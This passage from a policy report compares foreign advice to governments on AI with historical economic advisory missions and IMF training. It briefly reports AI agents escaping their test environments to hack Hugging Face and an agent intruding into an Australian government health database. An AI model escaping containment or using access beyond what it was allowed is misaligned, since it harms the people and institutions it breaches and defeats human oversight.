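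The US government is also wary of rules made by international bodies. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warning in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### A seminar with Google

Companies also help train officials. In May 2026 Google and the British foreign ministry partnered on a three-day event for governments of emerging economies at Wilton Park, a British conference centre. Officials and experts from Latin America, the Middle East and Africa discussed readiness, skills, regulation and public services. They also heard from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory.

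Wilton Park's *Harnessing and adopting AI* (2026) says that governments should promote "cloud-first" policies, national AI skills, modern data systems and risk-based regulation. Speakers in the opening session cited a Google framework with much the same list. Google sells cloud computing, so it would gain from cloud-first policies. These policies may still be good advice, since a small ministry can rarely run its own data centre well, but officials should also hear from someone who does not sell cloud services.

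Google evidently did not control everything participants said, since they called for binding rules on high-risk uses of AI by governments, with audits and remedies for citizens. They also wanted governments to have a real choice of suppliers.

Non-profits such as AI Safety Asia, which trains civil servants, do not sell cloud services, but their donors may still gain officials who share the donors' concerns. The sponsors of the Chilean programme at the University of Chicago hoped for something similar, and most of the students they funded did not disagree with them, although they were free to do so.

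### What the programmes measure

Participants at Wilton Park urged governments to stop judging progress by the number of pilot projects or officials trained, and suggested measuring results such as faster decisions, less fraud and fairer access to services. These are better measures of whether AI is useful, but most do not show whether an official has learned to regulate it.

UNESCO reports how many countries it has reached and what its assessments found, and it mentions evaluating the assessment process. There appears to be no published study of whether the assessments made officials or institutions more capable. Other programmes also tend to describe their work by the countries signed up, the courses promised or the money sought.

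Some data on institutions exists. Participants at Wilton Park heard about a study of 135 countries in which governments were carrying out only 55 per cent of nearly 500 AI policies and other frameworks. But nobody has linked such figures to training, and a correlation would not by itself show that training works, because governments that send their officials on courses may already be more serious about AI.

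Testing officials before and after a course would not be hard. The Latin American system that scores 3.9 million children for risk would make a good exercise. Its developers reported a score of 0.94 on a common measure of how well a model ranks cases, on which 1 is perfect. This score is easily mistaken for 94 per cent accuracy. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that, at the risk level that triggered an alert, the system missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. A trainer could show officials the 0.94 score and see whether they asked how many such children the system missed. Repeating the exercise a year later would show whether they remembered, and how many still worked for the government.

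The lack of evidence matters more if governments rely on training to make rules work. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) examines 327 policy documents from the African Union, the G20 and two Asian and Pacific groups, and concludes that these bodies encourage countries to follow AI rules by helping them build the necessary skills, with little use of penalties. This suits countries that want to comply but do not know how. But the documents describe what governments intend, so they cannot show that the approach works.

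### Why short projects leave little behind

African critics doubt that training will last if nothing else changes. Hanyurwimfura found that foreign partners in Rwanda tend to pay for individual projects. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42 per cent of top AI researchers move abroad, and note that companies in rich countries can offer higher salaries and better equipment. The UN's financing report suggests incentives for graduates to stay, or for experts abroad to help train others at home.

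Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the main problem is a lack of demand, and that auditors will acquire the necessary skills once someone requires audits and pays for them. Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas worked with the German aid agency GIZ to assess 13 AI projects in Africa, Asia and the Pacific, including a landslide warning system in Rwanda and a tool for estimating coffee yields in Uganda. The developers shared their data and models willingly, and in every project Eticas found risks that they could reduce. But a team that followed all the recommendations gained no certificate, no advantage in bidding for contracts and no better chance of funding.

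Work in South America supports the view that the skills sometimes already exist locally. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires examined a system that predicted teenage pregnancies in the Argentine province of Salta. They reconstructed its method from published information and found faults in its training data. In Chile, a university laboratory has assessed more than a dozen public systems since 2021.

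Skills are also of little use to auditors who cannot get access to a system. Amnesty International tried to audit one that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records but could not get access to it, a problem that more training would not have solved.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard want aid agencies and charities to fund AI projects only if they are independently audited. This is a form of conditionality, although it would mainly bind those who build and run the systems. Funders could introduce the requirement immediately, whereas a law might take years. But if they required audits before local people could carry them out, most of the work would probably go to foreign firms. A funder could avoid this by paying for a local university to take part in each audit.

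### Whose risks officials learn about

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, argue that governments have hardly considered African views in the debate on AI safety. They worry that a focus on technical dangers will leave out harms that Africans already face. Their examples include altered audio clips during Kenya's 2022 election, AI-generated hate speech during Ethiopia's war in Tigray and police use of facial recognition in Uganda. They also fear that automation will take away the call-centre and other outsourced work that several African countries have attracted.

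The African Union's AI strategy has similar priorities. Okolo and Raji note that it gives special attention to environmental damage, unemployment and the loss of African knowledge and cultural identity. The European Union's AI law instead sorts AI systems by risk.

It is not clear that most foreign programmes teach the wrong risks. UNESCO's assessments covered rural internet access, local languages and the shortage of women in science, which are not the main concerns of Californian AI laboratories. The criticism applies more to courses on frontier AI. Participants at Wilton Park heard that, where public services were already overstretched, failing to adopt AI could be as risky as using it, a message that also suits sponsors that sell AI.

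The best reply to the critics is that some dangers will reach a country whatever its priorities. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Center on International Cooperation reports that on 23 September Australia's prime minister revealed a similar intrusion, in which an OpenAI agent got into a government database of health statistics. Australia had not built that agent, and a poorer country with weaker computer security could suffer the same kind of intrusion and take longer to notice.

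Segun and colleagues accept part of this reply. They call the risks of frontier models "universal", although they expect some countries to suffer more than others. Their disagreement is mainly about who decides what matters and what gets attention first.

The two lists of risks also overlap. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a team led by Chinese and British researchers, ranks crime and other misuse, false information, and failures of critical systems as the most pressing dangers. It says that catastrophic risks also need preparation, but that the conditions that could cause them are poorly understood.

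The same team reviewed 24 countries and found most of them stronger on institutions than on testing. Fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents. An official who learns to report an incident, preserve the evidence and warn other agencies can use those skills whether the incident involves a fraudster's deepfake or an escaped AI agent. A course could therefore teach much that applies to both without settling which is worse. Officials would still have to decide how much time to spend preparing for a loss of control over AI when they cannot yet enforce their privacy laws.

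### The proposal for an African institute

Segun and colleagues propose an AI safety institute for all of Africa. Kenya is the only African member of the international network of such institutes. In a survey with data up to November 2023, only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

The institute would test models developed in Africa, study risks in the region and suggest policies. It would work with universities and civil society, and set up local teams for problems such as political disinformation. It would also help regulators, many of whom already have laws they could use. Thirty-six African countries have data protection laws and 39 have cybersecurity or cybercrime laws.

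The proposal includes two related projects: a warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, to be tested in at least 25 African languages, and an annual African Union forum where governments could share model laws and negotiate together with technology companies. The forum would have an initial mandate of at least ten years, which would help avoid the problem of short projects. Companies would also find it harder to ignore 55 governments than one.

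A shared institute makes sense because few African countries could afford their own. Testing frontier models often requires a lot of computing power, and Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers. Segun and colleagues want the institute to obtain access to more computing power. It would also need access to unreleased models, which companies grant to few institutes.

They also do not say what the institute would cost. They hope companies and non-profits will help pay for their plans, but an institute that took money from AI companies would have a conflict of interest when it tested their models. If African governments paid for its core staff, it could accept foreign money for computing power and still publish results that embarrassed a donor.

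## What the cases share and whether they compare with AI

The five economic cases are over and the four AI cases are still under way, so the last column of this table is much more certain for the first five rows.

| Case | Who paid, and what could bias the advice | Who at home accepted it | Whom the advisers answered to | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American advice on Latin American central banks | Client governments hired Kemmerer, and a New York bank paid him a secret retainer; Triffin worked for the Federal Reserve | Presidents and legislatures, several of them under dictators | Client governments; in Triffin's case also the Federal Reserve | Foreign loans, then a costly defence of gold; the banks survived with looser rules |
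| Chicago's training of Chilean economists | The US aid agency and the Ford Foundation, at a time when American officials feared left-wing economics | A Catholic university and some businesses, later a military government | Their university and its sponsors | An open economy and two deep slumps; elected governments kept much of the policy |
| Winsemius in Singapore | The UN and Singapore at first; his later pay is unclear | The ruling party and its allied unions | Ministers | Full employment by 1971; a wage policy that contributed to the 1985 recession |
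| Sachs in Poland | George Soros's foundation, openly | The finance minister and parliament; voters soon turned against the government | Polish ministers | An end to hyperinflation, a deep recession, then strong growth |
| Harvard in Russia | The US government; two advisers also invested in Russia | A small group of reformers | The US government, though Russia could end the project | Rapid privatisation, a stock market and a lawsuit |
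| Advice on national AI policy | Aid agencies, donors and AI companies, some of which sell technology | Ministries; public opinion is largely unknown | Ministries and funders | A policy and an agency in Rwanda; long delays in Ghana |
| Scientific panels on AI safety | Governments and charities; some members work for AI companies | Most UN members, but not the United States | The British government; the UN General Assembly | Widely publicised reports, no known change in policy |
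| Network of AI safety institutes | Member governments; testers need companies' permission to see unreleased models | Ten members | Each institute's own government | At least three joint tests and a guide |
| AI capacity-building programmes | Governments, charities and companies, some of which gain customers | The officials who take part | Mostly the funders | Many assessments and courses, little evidence of lasting skills |

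### Patterns and exceptions

Nearly all of these advisers, or the people who paid them, had something to gain beyond a fee. There is much less evidence that this changed their advice. Kemmerer recommended much the same reforms before and after he took the bank's money. The Tony Blair Institute's preference for Oracle's health records over a rival's and Andrei Shleifer's support for an oil scheme while he held oil shares look more suspicious. Secrecy was more clearly harmful, because clients who did not know about a payment or an investment could not allow for it. But openness did not remove all suspicion, judging by the Polish far right's view of Soros and Sachs.

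Advice tended to last when local officials already wanted something similar and could change the advice they were given. Raúl Prebisch rewrote a British plan for Argentina's central bank, and Goh Keng Swee had his own industrial plan before Winsemius arrived in Singapore. Russia is the main exception. The reformers around Anatoly Chubais wanted Harvard's advice as much as any client in the table, but they had too little support in parliament to enact all of it. Chile is harder to classify, because its own economists wrote the programme but a dictatorship imposed it.

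Advisers answered to whoever paid them or could dismiss them. Only Harvard's advisers had to pay anything back, and the money went to the United States. The people a policy affected could at best punish their own politicians, as Polish voters did. Nobody has yet penalized an adviser in the AI cases.

Several advisers were also confident in rules that worked badly once conditions changed, such as Kemmerer's reserve requirements and Chile's fixed exchange rate in 1982. Staying longer helped Winsemius notice that wage restraint was no longer useful, but the wage increases he then proposed came too fast for many firms. Looser rules also carried risks. In Paraguay, Triffin's central bank did not prevent years of rapid inflation.

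### The cases people remember

The economic cases are not a random sample of advisory missions. Historians write about Kemmerer because he was famous, about Winsemius because Singapore grew rich, and about Harvard because of the lawsuit. Competent missions with small results, such as an improved customs form, are recorded only in archives. Even Winsemius's missions to Jamaica and Suriname get little attention.

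The cases therefore cannot show how often foreign advice succeeds. They are better evidence of what can happen. For example, one case of a respected adviser with a secret retainer is enough to show that this is possible.

Memory also distorts the cases people do remember. The economist Albert Hirschman, who advised the Colombian government in the 1950s, thought later generations judged foreign advisers harshly. Bianchi's *Hirschman and the Visiting-Economist Syndrome* recounts Hirschman's favourite example, Jean Gustave Courcelle-Seneuil, a Frenchman who taught economics at the University of Chile in the 1850s. The government followed his advice on banking, and the university put up a bust of him. A century later, Chilean writers were still blaming him for almost everything that had gone wrong with the economy.

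Hirschman also found that Latin American officials often dismissed partial successes, such as drought relief in north-eastern Brazil, as complete failures. He had been a visiting economist himself, so he had some reason to want advisers' work judged more favorably. But he also accused his colleagues of applying imported doctrines more rigidly abroad than anyone applied them at home.

The AI cases have a different bias, because they are the largest and most visible current programmes and none is old enough to have become legendary. Studies of less famous advisers can correct some of the bias, at least in the economic cases.

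### Foreign experts in the Gulf monarchies

The six Gulf monarchies hire foreign experts for everything from schools to traffic. In *Adviser to the King* (2019), the political scientist Calvert Jones investigated whether these experts improve rulers' decisions and win public support for reform. She spent nineteen months in the region between 2009 and 2017 and interviewed more than 65 experts, most of whom worked on education. She also watched some of the experts with rulers at palace events.

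Jones found that experts were most useful at the start. They collected data that rulers had never seen and were often frank about what it meant. One adviser described an early report on Bahrain's schools by the consulting firm McKinsey as "quite thorough, revealing things that were very embarrassing".

Experts were frank at first, but many decided to say less once they learned that they could lose their jobs and visas without explanation, that rival consultants were waiting to replace them, and that rulers would blame them if a reform failed. One adviser in the United Arab Emirates planned to reform the country's schools in seven years. The education minister cut this to five and the prime minister to three, and the adviser went along despite his doubts. Another adviser warned officials that no country had reformed its schools without a lot of time and commitment, and they replied that this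 was excellent because they would be the first.

Having experts around made some rulers overconfident. Jones relies heavily on the accounts of the experts, who had reason to blame their employers. She also had no similar reforms without foreign advisers for comparison. But the experts' accounts are more believable because several admitted to behaviour that reflected badly on them. One, for example, had made up performance indicators.

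To study public support, Jones ran three experiments with students at two universities in Kuwait. Each student read a mock news story about a government reform. Within each experiment, the stories differed only in what they said about the experts, except that in the first experiment half the students read about schools and half about infrastructure. Jones then combined whether the student supported the plan and what share of Kuwaitis the student thought would support it into a single score.

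| Students | What the story said about experts | Average support (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| 281 women | Did not mention any | 67 |
| Same group | International experts were helping | 63 |
| 200 women | The experts were American | 63 |
| Same group | The experts were Kuwaiti | 71 |
| Same group | The experts were Chinese | 71 |
| 167 men | The experts had "arrived yesterday" | 49 |
| Same group | The experts had lived and worked in Kuwait for ten years | 71 |

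Mentioning international experts lowered support slightly, though chance would not easily explain the drop. It also made the women more optimistic about progress in general. Those who read about experts predicted that Kuwait, which had never won a Nobel Prize, would win nearly ten in the next decade, compared with about six in the group that read nothing about experts.

In the second experiment, Chinese experts did as well as Kuwaiti ones, which suggests that the students did not simply dislike foreigners. Jones thinks Kuwaitis had seen too many failed reforms led by Western consultants. Her explanation is plausible, but she did not test it. If she is right, Chinese trainers in AI may start with an advantage that they would lose once their own projects disappointed people.

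The effect of time in the country was much larger, though an adviser who "arrived yesterday" would put most people off. The experiments were also limited because the students were young and educated, the reforms were imaginary, and part of each score was a guess about other people's opinions. They covered only Kuwait, a rich country that can afford to hire and fire consultants.

Jones (2019), in *All the King's Consultants*, concludes that the public trusts experts who have stayed for years, but that these experts are the most likely to have stopped telling rulers the truth. Jones advises experts to concentrate on fact-finding and to be more willing to quit. The scientific panels on AI safety already limit themselves to fact-finding, and no single government can dismiss their members at will.

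### Ten American aid projects in Russia

A year before its review of Harvard's work, GAO examined ten less famous projects in Russia in *Foreign Assistance* (1995). Together they were worth $64.6 million, about 5 per cent of what USAID had committed to the country. GAO chose projects that varied in region, size and type of aid, and visited the sites.

Two projects, on coal and housing, met or exceeded their aims. Five others met some of their aims, and three met few or none, though one had barely begun. The successful projects had strong support at every level of government and American staff who lived in Russia. They backed reforms that Russians had already started, and planned for the benefits to continue after the money ran out.

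The housing project had all of these. The Urban Institute, an American research organisation, kept two advisers in Moscow from 1992 and gave Russians important jobs on its staff. It received free office space, which was scarce and expensive, and helped the government with 38 laws, regulations and decrees. By contrast, consultants on a commercial property project flew in, made quick diagnoses and left. Russian officials said that project had little or no effect.

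Courses on AI could fail the way a training project for Russian health professionals did. The participants went to the United States and learned about health care financing as planned, but they came home without the authority, expertise or money to change the system, and the government's reform plans had changed in the meantime.

The auditors also found that a contractor had rated a heating project highly in 1993 and reported that the project's new equipment was in use, but some of that equipment was still in boxes in 1995.

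Ten hand-picked projects cannot prove that these traits cause success. The auditors identified the traits after they knew the results, and a project that is going well may attract official support instead of depending on it. USAID objected that the auditors had judged parts of larger programmes in isolation, and said that the programmes as a whole were helping to reform Russia. GAO replied that each part was supposed to contribute to reform and that some would not.

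USAID nonetheless agreed to favour projects with these traits, and GAO confirmed in June 1996 that it was doing so. That does not show whether the later projects worked better. Harvard's advisers had lived in Moscow and had powerful friends in the government, but those two advantages were clearly not enough. They lacked the broad support that the housing and coal projects had.

### The IMF's advice and training

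The IMF spends around $400 million a year, about a third of its administrative budget, on technical advice and training for its members. In *The IMF and Capacity Development* (2022), a report for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, Kell, Stedman and colleagues assessed the advice and training provided from 2012 to 2020. They used interviews, surveys, project records and 19 country case studies.

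In a survey of officials in countries that had received a lot of help from the IMF, 93 per cent of respondents agreed that projects had achieved their near-term aims and 90 per cent that they had a lasting effect on institutions. In the IMF's own records, just over 55 per cent of projects were rated as largely satisfactory. The two sets of figures measure different things, and the records were incomplete. But the help was almost always free, so officials who hoped for more of it had a good reason to rate it favourably.

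The evaluators found the case studies more useful. Georgia and Sri Lanka both received a lot of advice while borrowing from the IMF. The loan conditions led both countries to make progress on it, but only Georgia became committed to the reforms. When the loan programmes ended, Georgia continued the reforms, while Sri Lanka reversed those it had never really wanted. Among recipients who answered the survey, 57 per cent thought that linking advice to loan programmes risked an undesirable expansion of conditions. The evaluators also feared that governments would stop trusting experts whose recommendations became terms of a loan.

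Kell and colleagues conclude that ownership is the most important influence on success. This fits the economic cases, but the argument can become circular. If the evidence that Georgia owned its reforms is that it kept them, ownership cannot explain why it kept them. The evaluators acknowledge that the IMF has done little to measure ownership. A fair test would record a government's commitment before anyone knew the outcome.

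Moldova shows that the benefits of even useful training can fade. The IMF helped Moldovan officials with technical work but did not address problems with pay and staff retention across the public sector. Much of the new capacity disappeared, and the IMF had to provide the help again.

### Whether the economic record applies to AI

The argument for comparing these cases with AI is that the relationship between advisers and governments seems much the same in both fields. A government lacks expertise, turns to outsiders with interests of their own, and has to live with the result after they leave. An official who would keep quiet about a bad school reform for fear of losing a contract would do the same about a bad AI strategy.

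On balance, the comparison with foreign economic advice works well for advice on how a country buys, uses and regulates AI at home, but less well for advice on frontier AI. The argument against the comparison is that AI differs from banking and budgets in ways that could change what makes advice good.

### Harm that crosses borders

Economic policy mostly affects the country that adopts it. If Poland's plan had failed in 1990, Poles would have suffered most. A failure of frontier AI can harm people in countries that had no part in building the system, as happened in Australia when an OpenAI agent got into a government database. Outsiders therefore have a stake in how a country controls its AI developers, but they rarely have one in its wage policy.

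A government may be fully committed to lax AI rules that put its neighbours at risk, which weakens the lesson that ownership should come first. But few countries have frontier developers, and some of those that do also send advisers. When Kemmerer advised foreign governments, American investors stood to lose money if those governments managed their finances badly. With frontier AI, the risk is mostly to the countries receiving advice from what developers in the adviser's country do, so Kenya has a better claim to a say in American safety rules than the United States has to a say in Kenya's.

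A genuine stake in another country's affairs can become a pretext for taking control of them. Foreign creditors had a real interest in Dominican customs revenue, and the United States used the country's debts and disorder to justify taking over collection. The threat of harm across borders therefore strengthens the lesson about accountability, especially as people in one country usually have no way to question officials or companies in another.

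None of this affects most current advice on national AI policy. Rwanda's plan for schools, data and start-ups will mainly help or harm Rwandans, so the case for local ownership is as strong as it was for a central bank.

### Governments that do not control the developers

The lesson that ownership makes advice succeed is weaker for frontier AI safety, because most governments would lack the power to act even if they were committed to it. Leszek Balcerowicz could free Poland's prices once parliament had passed the laws, but Rwanda's ICT minister cannot decide how OpenAI tests its next model. The Russian health professionals had a similar problem when they came home with new knowledge and no authority.

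Governments have far more control over how people use AI in their own countries. They can decide what a hospital buys, who pays when a system injures someone, and whether the police may use facial recognition. The economic lesson about ownership holds for these decisions.

The difference is also smaller than it first appears, because Kemmerer's clients did not control everything they depended on either. They could pass a banking law but could not make New York lenders keep lending or other countries keep buying copper. A health service that depends on one foreign company's model is similarly exposed, which strengthens the lesson about relying on outsiders' goodwill.

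### Loans, chips and access to models

Economic advice was often influential because money came with it. *Kemmerer y el Banco de la República* observes that every country Kemmerer advised in the 1920s gained access to American capital. Bianchi reports that Hirschman thought advisers owed their standing at least partly to connections in their home countries.

Access to models, chips and computing power could play the same role in AI. It could in one respect give suppliers more power than lenders had, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can cut a customer off the same day, whereas a bank that has paid out a loan can only refuse the next one. Chips are more like loans, since they usually keep working after delivery.

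So far this power is mostly potential. In none of the AI cases is a government known to have changed its rules to keep access to chips or models. Suppliers also compete, and open models give governments an alternative, though running them still requires computers.

If suppliers or their governments start to attach conditions to access, the lesson about conditionality will apply at least as strongly. Sri Lanka's example suggests that governments would follow rules they disliked for as long as they needed that access. That might be enough to deal with a short-term danger, but it would be a poor way to build a regulator.

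### A younger science

Economists in 1925 had decades of experience with the gold standard and still misjudged how it would work in a slump. AI safety researchers have much less experience to draw on, the technology changes quickly, and they are still working out how to test AI agents.

The speed of change in AI strengthens the lesson against giving every country the same detailed rules, since any of them may soon be out of date. It also weakens the case for having advisers live in a country for years. An adviser who has spent ten years in Kigali will know which official can get something done, but may know less about the latest models than someone who has just arrived from an AI laboratory. The Urban Institute's staff in Moscow had less of this problem, because mortgages and rents change slowly.

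Because AI is a younger field than economics, it has fewer experts without ties to the companies, which makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid.

Finally, it is harder to tell whether advice has worked in AI safety than in economics. Poles could see within three months that inflation was falling, and Chile's central bankers could see their gold reserves shrinking. If a government requires AI safety tests and no accident happens, it may never learn whether the tests prevented one. It could therefore follow bad advice for years without noticing, or conclude that good advice was a waste of money.
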